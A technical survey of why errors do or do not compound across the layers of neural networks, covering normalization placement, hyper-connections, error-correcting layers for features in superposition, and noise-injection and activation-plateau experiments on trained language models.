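The more common remedy is to rescale the activations to a standard size. In a pre-norm transformer, each layer rescales a copy of the residual stream, computes its update from the copy, and adds the update to the original stream. *DepthBench* (2026) describes this as the predominant design in current language models. The original transformer used post-norm, which adds the update first and then rescales the whole stream.

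The order greatly affects errors. Suppose the stream entering a layer has squared relative error r, and the update computed from it has 2r. In a network without a skip path, r then doubles at every layer. In a post-norm network whose updates are as large as the stream, each layer mixes the old stream and the update equally, so r grows by a factor of 1.5.

In a pre-norm network, all updates have about the same size, because each layer computes its update from a rescaled input, but the stream keeps growing. Let its squared length be k times that of one update. The next update then makes up only 1/(k + 1) of the new stream, and the squared relative error becomes

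(k·r + 2r)/(k + 1) = r·(k + 2)/(k + 1).

Starting from k = 1, these factors multiply to (L + 2)/2 after L layers.

| Design | After 10 layers | After 50 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip path | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Post-norm | 58 | 6.4 × 10^8 | 4.1 × 10^17 |
| Pre-norm | 6 | 26 | 51 |

Every layer in this example amplifies errors equally. The pre-norm network does better only because each new update is a smaller part of the total.

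Labatie proves a more general version of this result for residual networks with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron by its variation across a batch of inputs. The ratio of noise to signal grows only as a power of depth, which he attributes to each update being diluted as the stream grows. In his experiments, 500 residual blocks of two layers each changed the ratio about as much as 15 layers of a comparable network without skip paths.

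Normalization without a skip path has the opposite effect. In Labatie's batch-normalized networks without skip paths, the ratio grew exponentially. Batch normalization divides each neuron's output by its standard deviation, which amplifies the directions in which inputs barely differ. The noise is about equally strong in all directions, so this amplifies the noise too.

Dilution also limits the effect of fresh errors. Suppose the layers of a pre-norm network leave the relative error of their input unchanged, but every update adds a new, unrelated error of squared length σ². After 100 layers, the squared relative error is only about 4.2 times that of a single update, because the k-th error enters a stream that is already k times as large. The squared absolute error is about 420σ², compared with 100σ² for a simple sum. The absolute error therefore compounds mildly by the definition in the first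 section, but the growth of the stream more than offsets this.

### The cost of a growing stream

The same arithmetic applies to useful updates. If all updates are the same size and unrelated to one another, the hundredth makes up about 1% of the stream's squared length, so late layers have little influence on the result. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) notes that post-norm keeps the activations bounded but transmits signals poorly, while pre-norm transmits signals better but lets the stream grow without limit.

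Several designs are meant to strike a better balance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes DeepNorm, which multiplies the old stream by a constant α before adding the update, then rescales the sum. In the table's example, with α² set to 100 for a network of 100 layers, the squared relative error would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in total, and the stream would not grow at all. The drawback is that each update makes up only about 1% of the stream, starting from the first layer.

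How much the stream grows in practice depends heavily on such choices. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters. At the last layer, the variance of the stream in an ordinary pre-norm model was about 3.5 times that in a model with LayerNorm Scaling, a method meant to limit this growth. LayerRoPE reduces each layer's input from the stream and lets the model amplify the layer's output, which made the final variance four times that of the ordinary model. A larger stream doesn't necessarily mean a smaller relative error, because amplifying an update also amplifies the errors in it.

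### Attention at initialization

Transformers also contain attention layers, which replace each token's activations with a weighted average over other tokens. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) extends the theory to complete transformers and finds a sharp transition that depends on the size of the weights that determine these averages. When those weights are small, a random attention layer averages all tokens nearly equally, but when they are large, it attends to a few tokens that the random weights happen to favor. Networks with such large weights train poorly, and skip paths don't help.

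Equal weights produce a strong form of the ordered phase. Averaging cancels errors that are unrelated from token to token, but it also erases the differences between tokens. Without a skip path, all tokens become the same after one layer.

With a skip path, the placement of the normalization again determines how quickly tokens become similar. Let ρ be the average similarity between tokens, where 1 means identical. For attention layers alone, with the stream and the value weights both at standard strength, the rules in Giorlandino and Goldt imply that post-norm doubles ρ/(1 − ρ) at every layer. In a pre-norm network, each layer adds nearly the same vector to every token, so the distances between tokens stay constant while the stream grows. If ρ starts at 0.01, then after 30 layers 1 − ρ is about 10^−7 with post-norm and about 0.05 with pre-norm.

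A full transformer also has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Calculations for the complete network confirm that the collapse comes much later with pre-norm. In the same study, 60-layer transformers trained on short children's stories did not learn when their initial settings fell in either of the two failing regimes, as the theory predicted.

### When the skip path itself has a gain

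All of these residual designs rely on a skip path that passes the stream on unchanged or scaled by a known factor. *Hyper-connections* lack that guarantee. They split the residual stream into several parallel streams, typically four, and mix them at each layer with a small learned matrix. An error in the streams is then multiplied by the product of all these matrices.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this product in a language model with 27 billion parameters. The matrices are only 4 × 4, but their product could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000, and the model's loss jumped partway through training. Typical errors may have grown much less than this worst case, unless training aligned the matrices' most sensitive directions.

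They restricted every mixing matrix to nonnegative entries, with each row and column adding up to 1. Such a matrix computes weighted averages of the streams, so its operator norm is at most 1. A product of these matrices has the same properties, so the bound holds at any depth. In practice, the restriction holds only approximately, and the largest measured factor was about 1.6. The restricted model trained stably and scored higher than an ordinary residual model on all eight benchmarks.

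Perturbations don't grow in this part of the network because of the row and column sums of each matrix, which are easy to check. This explanation covers only the mixing of the streams, not the updates that attention and feed-forward layers add to them.

Repeated averaging also removes information. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) splits the streams into their mean, which the mixing matrices preserve, and the differences between them. Over 30 or more layers, the combined mixing matrix is almost uniform, so little of the early differences remains. Averaging therefore shrinks errors that differ between streams, along with the information in those differences, but leaves errors that are equal in all streams at full size.

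## Layers that correct errors

Averaging and layers with a gain below 1 shrink errors, but they also shrink the useful differences between activations. A network can avoid this trade-off if only certain activation values are valid. If an activation should be either 0 or 1, then 0.9 is probably a 1 with an error of −0.1, and rounding it to 1 removes the error without losing information. Rounding to the nearest valid value removes every error smaller than half the gap between valid values. Unlike cancellation, rounding works even if all the errors have the same sign.

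### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a circuit can compute reliably even if each of its components sometimes fails. In his design, a bundle of wires carries each bit, and after every computation a restoring stage sets each outgoing wire to the majority value of three incoming wires picked at random. If a fraction x of the incoming wires is wrong, each outgoing wire is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. One stage reduces the share of wrong wires from 10% to 2.8%, and a second reduces it to 0.23%.

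The voting components fail too. If each gives the wrong output 1% of the time, the share of wrong wires settles just above 1%, however many stages there are, because each stage adds fresh errors but removes nearly all the errors it inherits. If the components fail more than one time in six, voting removes too few errors, and the share of wrong wires drifts towards half.

A ReLU network can't round with a sudden jump, because its output changes continuously with its input. It can use a ramp instead, such as

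3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3).

The ramp is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises steeply between 1/3 and 2/3, and is 1 from there onwards. When the correct value is 0 or 1, it removes errors smaller than 1/3, reduces those between 1/3 and 1/2, and enlarges those just above 1/2. Its gain is 0 near the valid values and 9 on the slope between them.

### Features in superposition

Researchers widely assume that networks store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, by representing features as nearly orthogonal directions that interfere slightly. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) work out how a network could compute with such features over many layers without the interference overwhelming the signal.

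In this model, a feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Each of the m features has its own direction in a d-dimensional space, and the activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. At most s features are present at once, and s is much smaller than d.

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with a read-off vector. The features are *ε-linearly represented* if some set of read-off vectors gives readings within ε of the correct value (0 or 1) for every feature and input. The more common definition only requires that some threshold separate the readings when the feature is present from the readings when it is absent. The gap between the two groups of readings can then be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that meet this weaker definition, but no single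 layer can compute their AND in a form that also meets it.

Superposition itself sets a minimum for ε. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d, so each feature that is present slightly shifts the readings of all the others. If s features are present and their shifts have random signs, the shifts add up to about √(s/d). For a single feature in 10,000 dimensions, the shift is about 0.01.

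### Why layers of AND gates amplify errors

They study a computation called the *universal AND*, which takes m features and determines, for every pair, whether both are present. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

Sharing neurons between pairs greatly reduces the number needed. In the construction, each neuron takes a small random subset of the features as input and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are present. A later layer reads the AND of two features by averaging the neurons connected to both. If a third feature is present, it introduces error only in the few of those neurons it is also connected to. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m if the inputs are clean, and roughly as √m if they are in superposition.

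Errors can grow when a network stacks such layers. If an AND gate's inputs should both be 1 but have errors e₁ and e₂, it outputs 1 + e₁ + e₂. If those errors are independent, the mean squared error doubles. A tree of AND gates ten layers deep would multiply it by about 1,000. Shared neurons can make this worse, since each one also picks up small errors from the many absent features it reads. Hänni and colleagues note that the error could grow exponentially with depth, but they don't calculate a rate.

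### The correcting layer

Their remedy is to insert a correcting layer after every layer of ANDs. It works in four steps:

1. Read every feature from the incoming activations. Each of the m readings is 0 or 1 plus an error of at most ε.
2. Write each reading to a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random plus or minus sign at each neuron.
3. Round each neuron to the nearest of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A staircase of ramps like the one above does this with eight ReLUs per neuron, and each step is flat within 1/3 of an integer.
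4. Read each feature back by undoing the signs and averaging over its neurons.

The first two steps are linear, so a single d × d matrix performs both, and the layer does not need a separate neuron for each of the m features.

The layer can fail through *interference*. Each neuron receives readings from about m/√(ds) features, nearly all of them absent. The readings of absent features should be 0 but contain errors. The neuron adds up these errors, which have random signs, so their total is typically about ε·√(m/√(ds)). If the total exceeds 1/3, the neuron may no longer return to the correct integer.

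Error correction can also fail when features collide. If three features that are present write to the same neuron with the same sign, their sum is 3, which is beyond the end of the staircase. Hänni and colleagues assume that s is below d^(1/3), which makes these collisions rare. Overlaps between two features don't disrupt the rounding, but they do affect the last step, because a feature's average includes the few neurons it shares with other features that are present. This shifts its reading by about √(s/d).

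The theorem combines these calculations. Up to logarithmic factors, the layer works if the input error is below

d^(1/4) / (m^(1/2) s^(1/4)),

and its output error is then about √(s/d). (For s above 1, this limit is somewhat stricter than the interference calculation requires.) The output error does not depend on the input error. In the notation of the first section, the layer replaces the inherited error with a fresh one of fixed size, so nothing accumulates.

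Suppose m = d = 10,000 and s = 1. Each feature writes to about 100 neurons, and each neuron reads from about 100 features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the formulas give limits of 0.1 for the input error and 0.01 for the output error. The 0.1 only indicates the scale of the limit. An error of that size in every reading would typically shift a neuron by 0.1 × √100 = 1, far too much for the rounding to correct. An error of 0.01 shifts it by 0.1, which is well within the limit of 1/3.

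Packing in more features uses up the advantage:

| Features m, with d = 10,000 and s = 1 | Features per neuron | Scale of the tolerable input error | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the last row, m = d^1.5, and the layer produces errors as large as those it can tolerate. When m is below this limit, a network that alternates AND layers with correcting layers can carry out a logical circuit whose depth is any fixed power of m, using two network layers per circuit layer. The circuit must be sparse, with only a few features present at each stage.

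The theorem shows that correction works in principle as networks become very wide, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement at d = 10,000. At that width, the logarithmic factor in the theorem's output error is about 9, which cancels nearly all of the tenfold advantage in the first row.

### What the random signs contribute

The incoming errors don't have to be random, because the layer's own random signs scramble any error pattern fixed before the weights are drawn. The theorem also holds for inputs an adversary chose in advance. The probability that it fails, over the random choice of weights, falls faster than any power of m.

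It is harder to check a particular layer once its weights are fixed. Suppose we know only that each reading is off by at most ε. The errors might then all line up with the signs of some neuron's weights and shift that neuron by ε·m/√(ds). If the previous correcting layer left errors of √(s/d), the shift could be as large as m/d. This is below 1/3 only if m is less than d/3, when the network doesn't need superposition, so this simple check fails for the networks where error correction in superposition is useful. In the example with 10,000 features, the bound on the shift is 1, while the typical shift is 0.1. A calculation that used more information about the weights might do better.

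### Random networks and designed layers

The same paper has a separate theorem about randomly initialized networks, which doesn't concern correction. It shows that the AND of any two features can be read from one layer with Gaussian weights and no biases. The readout adds the outputs of neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those where the signs differ. The two groups cancel on average if at most one feature is present, but the neurons with matching signs respond more strongly if both are. After scaling, the difference is within ε of the AND if the layer has about 1/ε² neurons, again up to logarithmic factors.

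A later layer could therefore read the AND of every pair from a random layer, but this does not mean that the random layer removes errors. As the previous section explained, a ReLU layer with He initialization has a gain of 1, so it passes on a small error at full size.

Hänni and colleagues designed the correcting layer, though parts of it are random. Its matrix contains the read-off vectors of the incoming features, and its biases place the flat parts of the staircase around the integers. Ordinary initialization provides neither. Gross and colleagues, who doubted that there is a short explanation for why errors fail to compound, cite this work for error correction in randomly initialized networks, which is a looser claim than Hänni and colleagues prove.

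### From logic gates to whole circuits

*Circuits in Superposition* (2024), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, extends the approach from AND gates, a very restricted kind of computation, to whole small networks, called circuits, which share the neurons of one large network. It assumes that only a few circuits are active on any input and that each tolerates a little noise. Its calculation of how errors pass between layers was wrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that the noise grows too much from layer to layer, and a correction notice from August 2025 directs readers to a repaired version.

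*Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) describes a network d neurons wide that contains T circuits, each w neurons wide, of which z are active. The network copies every circuit neuron to several of its own neurons, and any two neurons from different circuits have at most one of those network neurons in common. Active circuits still leak a little into the inactive circuits that share their neurons. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits turn this leakage into noise and send some of it back to the active ones. A circuit's weights are present even when it is inactive, so all T circuits contribute to the noise.

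Without suppression, the squared error would grow by a factor of about Tw/d at every layer. In superposition, the circuits have more neurons in total than the network does, so Tw/d is greater than 1 and the error would grow exponentially.

The repaired construction stops most of the noise with the flat part of the ReLU. An inactive circuit should output exactly 0, and the construction requires that small errors leave it there. Noise then gets through only at the few neurons that active circuits are using. The error in inactive circuits stays constant with depth. In active circuits, the mean squared error at layer l is about

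(l − 1)·zTw²/d².

The network corrects errors only in whether a circuit is on or off. The values inside an active circuit may be continuous, and the error in them still accumulates. This error doesn't compound, because it grows only in proportion to depth.

To keep even the largest errors small, the network can compute only about d²/(z²w²) circuits, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. The estimate depends on reshuffling, at every layer, which circuits share neurons. If the same circuits kept sharing neurons, the leakage would return to the circuits it came from, and the errors would be much larger. Von Neumann randomized the wiring in his restoring stages for a similar reason.

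### A test with hand-set weights

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the construction on circuits that rotate a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at each layer. Each circuit also has an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. The post sets all the weights by hand, so the test shows what a network can do but doesn't show what training would produce.

The indicator shows how much depends on the choice of activation function. A network could copy it with a single ReLU, as ReLU(2α − 1). This maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it doubles any small error in an active circuit's indicator at every layer. Two ReLUs can form a step instead:

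ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

The step removes every error below 0.25. The rotating vector can't be corrected this way, because every direction is valid. Its error is neither amplified nor removed while the circuit is active.

The largest test packed 557 circuits of four neurons each into a network 1,000 neurons wide, so 2,228 circuit neurons shared 1,000 real ones. The average circuit was more accurate than a constant guess for the first three of five rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. With two active circuits, all 557 beat that baseline on the first rotation, but at least one fell short on each later rotation. With three active circuits, at least one fell short on the first rotation.

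The squared error also grew faster than the linear prediction. Once some indicators were off by more than 0.25, the step no longer removed their errors, which switched on neurons that should have been silent. Those neurons let in more noise, which switched on other silent neurons. Correction kept the gain near zero for small errors but made the failure more abrupt once errors passed the threshold.

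The predictions hold when T(w/d)² is below about 0.004. For circuits of width w = 4 in a network of width d = 1,000, that allows 250 circuits, which would fit side by side without superposition. The maximum number of circuits grows with the square of the network's width. If the same threshold applies at width 10,000, the network could hold 25,000 circuits, which together have ten times as many neurons as the network.

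It is unclear whether real models need this much sharing. The post reports very early results from splitting GPT-2 Small into independent components, which rarely outnumbered the neurons in a layer. If later results confirm this, the model may have less interference to correct than these constructions assume.

### Redundancy in modular addition

Trained networks show signs of a different kind of correction in modular addition, where the network computes the remainder of a + b after division by n. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks with one to four layers on this task. They found that most neurons respond to the inputs as waves of a particular frequency. Their simplified model gives each candidate answer k the score

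cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + cos(2πf₂(k − a − b)/n) + ⋯,

with one term for each frequency the network has learned. Every term equals 1 at the correct answer. At a wrong answer, some terms may be close to 1, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

A few frequencies are therefore enough to separate the correct answer from the others. For n = 59 and five randomly chosen frequencies, the theorem implies at least a 90% chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. An error in the scores changes the network's answer only if it is large enough to close this gap.

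In deeper networks, some neurons in later layers repeat the first layer's computation. These networks used fewer frequencies than shallow ones, yet had lower loss and larger gaps between the right and wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues interpret the repetition as an error-correcting code, and conjecture that it makes the probability of a wrong answer shrink exponentially with the number of layers.

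This is redundancy rather than rounding. The repeated votes widen the gap, and choosing the highest score at the end removes whatever error remains. McCracken and colleagues also added noise to the weights of one group of neurons at a time in a network trained on addition modulo 91. The loss stayed stable even when the noise typically changed each weight by about a fifth. This shows robustness, but the test didn't track whether later layers removed the errors. Averaging over many similar neurons could produce the same result.

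### Does training produce correcting layers?

Most experiments on computation in superposition train networks with a single hidden layer and clean inputs. Such a network receives no errors from earlier layers, so learning to correct them would not reduce its loss. In the construction from *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards.

The results so far also differ on what training finds. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained one-layer networks on the universal AND with 100 inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and three inputs present at a time. These networks connected every neuron to every input, whereas Hänni and colleagues' construction connects each neuron to only a few. Each weight took one of two values, one positive and one negative, in a seemingly random pattern. Newgas estimates that averaging over so many neurons gives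 a smaller error than the sparse design when few inputs are present. Training appears to have found a solution that relies on cancellation.

The loss function matters too. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with about two inputs active at a time. Under the usual squared-error loss, the network computed half of the outputs perfectly and did not compute the rest. When they penalized the fourth power of the error, which makes large errors count much more, it computed all 100 about equally well.

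In this solution, each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. An active input also pushes all the other neurons slightly below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero. To test whether the combinations identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons. The network then gave its largest output for the second input every time. They think the solution is probably an example of the sparse random codes Hänni and colleagues proposed, but leave open whether anything like the correcting layers would appear in a deeper network.

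Preliminary experiments in *Circuits in Superposition 2* hint that noise pushes training in this direction. Circuits in one-layer networks connected to many neurons when the inputs were clean, but to only a few when the inputs contained noise, as they would in a later layer. Having fewer connections limits how much noise can enter. The post calls this weak evidence. The networks used the squared-error loss, which is probably a poor choice for encouraging superposition, but according to the post this shouldn't affect a network's need to keep noise from growing. Sparse connections make correction easier, but they don't show that a trained network rounds its activations to valid values. Hänni and colleagues cite plateaus in GPT-2 Small, where small changes to the activations barely affect the output, as weak evidence of such a mechanism in language models.

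## What happens when noise is added to trained networks

Researchers can test which mechanisms a trained network uses by adding noise to one layer's activations and measuring how much of it reaches later layers. Cancellation, a gain below 1 and correction predict different results. Cancellation only requires the weights to be unrelated to the noise, so an untrained network should show it too. A gain below 1 shrinks all small errors by the same factor. Correction removes errors up to a threshold size, but only near activations that the network produces on real inputs. The most useful experiments therefore repeat the measurement on an untrained network or around artificial activations.

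### Noise fading in an image classifier

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained VGG-19, a 19-layer network, to sort small photographs into ten classes. They added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, scaling the noise to 10% of the input's length, and found that the relative error fell rapidly through the later layers.

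They explain this by comparing how much a layer stretches its actual input with how much it stretches random noise. Suppose a layer has weight matrix A and receives a list x of d activations. Its *layer cushion* is the largest number μ for which

μ ‖A‖_F ‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖

holds on every training input. The matrix stretches the input by at least μ‖A‖_F, but it typically stretches random noise by only ‖A‖_F/√d. The squared relative error is therefore multiplied by at most about 1/(dμ²).

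For a random matrix with d inputs, the cushion μ is about 1/√d, so the relative error stays the same. With 1,000 inputs, μ is about 0.03. If training raised it to 0.1, a single layer would reduce the squared relative error to a tenth of its value.

Large cushions at every layer are not enough, because noise is no longer random after it passes through a layer. The *interlayer cushion* deals with this by treating layers i to j as one. It is the largest μ for which μ‖J‖_F‖x‖ ≤ ‖Jx‖, where J takes the place of A and is the matrix that describes how layer j responds to tiny changes at layer i. Any alignment between the layers' matrices already affects ‖J‖_F. A further condition, *interlayer smoothness*, limits how much the noise can change J by switching neurons on or off.

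Arora and colleagues use these quantities to prove that the network can be compressed. They draw k matrices of random signs and store only k numbers, each measuring how well A matches one of them. Averaging the random matrices, weighted by these numbers, gives A plus an error that behaves much like Gaussian noise. The fewer numbers they store, the larger this error, but the later layers shrink it. The number of parameters needed for the whole network is roughly proportional to the sum over layers of

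1/(μᵢ² μᵢ→²),

where μᵢ→ is the smallest interlayer cushion from layer i onwards. If the smoothness condition holds, the compressed network's output on the training data stays within a chosen percentage of the original.

By this measure, the listed layers from the ninth onwards need only 1–3% of their parameters. The fourth and sixth need several times as many as they have, so the argument doesn't compress them. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful mainly for comparing layers. The argument was meant to explain why networks work on new data. A network that fits its training data with few parameters has little room to memorize it.

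The controls show that training produces the large cushions. The cushions were much smaller in a network with random weights, especially from the eighth layer onwards. They were also smaller in AlexNet, another image classifier, when it had memorized randomly shuffled labels. Training on meaningful data seems to align the weights with the signal, so the signal grows faster than the noise (a relative gain below 1). This does not protect against noise in the directions that the layers stretch most.

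### Noisy neurons

In analogue hardware, every neuron adds fresh noise. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021) calculates how this noise accumulates. In its simplest case, all the weights in a layer are equal, so each neuron receives the average of the previous layer's outputs. With 200 neurons per layer, averaging cancels most of the independent noise but none of the noise shared by all the neurons. Each layer multiplies the shared noise's variance by the squared slope of the activation function.

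They conclude that noise stops accumulating if the activation function's slope never exceeds 1. With steeper functions, they find that adding layers generally does not lower the signal-to-noise ratio below a certain limit. They report that their method also predicts the noise in trained networks.

With equal weights, each layer applies the same S-shaped curve to a single number. If the curve's steepest slope is at most 1, every input drifts towards 0.5, as in the ordered phase of random networks. The signal-to-noise ratio does not measure this loss of signal, because it divides the average output by its standard deviation without comparing the outputs for different inputs.

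If the steepest slope is 1.5, values above 0.5 move to 0.87 and values below it move to 0.13. The slope at both points is 0.44, so each layer removes about 80% of the inherited variance. The network still preserves which side of 0.5 the input was on. The curve therefore corrects errors, like the ramp in the previous section.

Trained networks have unequal weights, which can amplify noise even when the activation function has a shallow slope. In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and then added noise to one hidden layer at a time. Each hidden neuron used the standard sigmoid function, whose slope is at most 1/4. In a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, accuracy stayed near 94% until the noise variance reached about 0.02, then fell to 32% at a variance of 2.

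When they added noise after the activation function, it did more harm in earlier layers than in later ones. They attribute this to the weight matrices, each of which multiplied the noise variance by more than 1. But this explanation leaves out the sigmoids between the matrices, which each divide the variance by at least 16.

The largest network has hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons. If its weights were unrelated to the noise, noise in the first hidden layer would reach the output with at most 1.2 times its original variance, and noise in the last hidden layer with 6.8 times. Yet noise in the first layer did more damage, so training must have related the weights to the noise in some way. The later weight matrices may amplify early noise more than average, or the resulting output errors may be more likely to change the chosen digit.

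Noise added before the activation function did much less harm, because the sigmoid immediately shrinks it to at most a quarter of its size. Additive noise in earlier layers was also no longer consistently the most harmful. Maksimov and colleagues then replaced each noisy neuron with three copies and averaged them, so that some of the noise cancelled. This improved accuracy whether the noise entered before or after the activation function, and returned it almost to normal when the noise entered before.

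They found no network trained without noise whose weight matrices reduced the variance. In their earlier work, adding noise during training did produce such matrices. A network may need to encounter errors during training to learn to suppress them this way.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Language models respond to noise less uniformly. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed the activations of GPT-2 Small after its first layer, at the last token of ten-token texts. They rotated the activation vector in a random direction without changing its length, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. When they started from real activations, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which adds an error 68% as long as the original vector.

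They repeated the test around random activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and the predictions began to change immediately. Cancellation alone can't explain the difference, because the weights and the type of noise were the same in both cases. Correction would produce the flat region around real activations, with a threshold at its edge, which they call an activation plateau. But Heimersheim cautions that there may be trivial explanations, and that the result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

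They also found that rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than rotating it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because follow-up work suggested that a flaw in the baseline might explain much of the difference.

### Stable regions and untrained models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) added the missing control, an untrained model, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token texts, gradually shifted the activations after the first layer from one text's to the other's, and measured how far the final activations moved. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

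As the blend shifted from the first text to the second, the output of trained models stayed on a plateau close to the first text's output, then jumped to the second's. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to the blend. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models. The architecture and random weights alone therefore do not produce plateaus.

The regions are also too large to be explained by a few neurons switching on or off. A single blend typically crosses one sharp boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates change sign. The regions seem to reflect meaning. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, when two texts that differed only in whether they ended with "mist" or "dust" were blended, the output changed almost linearly, with no jump. The small difference between the texts still showed in the output, so a stable region does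 not map all its points to exactly the same value.

These curves compare each change in the output with the total distance between the two texts' outputs. They would also look flat if the network amplified the difference between the texts and left the error at its original size, so a plateau does not prove that the error shrank in absolute terms. For the network's predictions, though, amplifying the difference can be as useful as removing the error.

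Janiak and colleagues saw similar behavior in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Later experiments used random and meaningful directions instead of blends of two texts, and did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

### Could normalization or saturation explain the plateaus?

A plateau might come from normalization, which hides changes in the length of the residual stream. The rotation experiments partly rule this out, because a rotation leaves the length unchanged. The untrained models also had normalization but showed no plateaus.

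Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, tested the objection more directly by running the blending experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed the normalization layers. The plateaus were almost identical. Normalization may still play a part in the original model, because the modified model started from ordinary GPT-2 and went through further training, during which other layers could have learned to do the same job. A model trained without normalization from the start would be a cleaner test.

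Holding the attention layers' output constant throughout the blend changed the curves little, but doing the same to the feed-forward layers removed the plateaus entirely. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper, so the effect builds up gradually over many layers. At the boundary, the feed-forward layers were also more sensitive to small changes in their input.

Correction is harder to separate from saturation, the tendency of activation functions to flatten out. A commenter on the post argued that the activation functions must obviously cause the plateaus. This could be true even if the network corrects errors, since the correcting layers described in the previous section also rely on the flat parts of activation functions. Saturation counts as correction only if the flat parts lie around the right values and the network keeps different values distinct.

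### Natural and artificial activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved activations along circles, keeping each activation's length constant, and measured how quickly the output changed. Where the output changes slowly, the layers bring nearby activations closer together, relative to other regions.

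The output moved slowly near both natural activations and artificial ones with matching mean and covariance. On a circle through two natural activations, however, the output moved much faster between them, so the layers pushed them apart. This barrier of fast movement was usually absent between two artificial activations. Its height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score between 0.94 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple saturation would not be expected to separate natural activations while leaving artificial ones together.

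Many layers also shortened the residual stream when it started from an artificial activation, although it normally grows from layer to layer. An update unrelated to the stream would make it slightly longer, so these layers' updates must have pointed partly against it. After more layers, growth returned towards its natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the activations back to a natural region, though they describe the work as largely exploratory.

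Activations can be in a natural region that is wrong for the request. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activations at the first token of a reply into the region associated with refusal made the model refuse a harmless request. The activations at later tokens mostly stayed in that region too.

They also used the regions to steer the model from English to Chinese. Sizing each push to land in the middle of the Chinese region worked better than using a fixed size tuned in advance. On web text, the share of predictions in other languages fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the regions affect what the model does.

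### Are meaningful directions special?

If a network corrects errors in features stored in superposition, it should be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push spread across several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They estimated the direction of a concept such as gender or wealth from pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. They then rotated activations after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B towards one of these directions, or towards a mixture of two, until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold.

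Let a and b be the parts of the push along the two directions, each divided by the push needed to cross the threshold in that direction alone. They fitted the boundary of the plateau with

|a|^p + |b|^p = 1.

If p = 2, single directions have no advantage over their mixtures. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger push than a single direction does. As p goes to infinity, each direction has its own independent threshold.

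The median was 2.30 for the concept directions, 2.16 and 2.19 for directions found by two automatic methods, and between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control directions. The strictest control used differences between activations from randomly paired texts, which have the same statistics as real activations but no shared meaning. The average for the concept directions stayed above 2.2 in five other models, including Qwen3-1.7B, and with different layers, threshold sizes or response measures.

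But the effect is small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions needs a push about 5% larger than a single direction does, compared with 41% larger if the thresholds were fully independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think that imperfect estimates of the true features make p look too low. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones.

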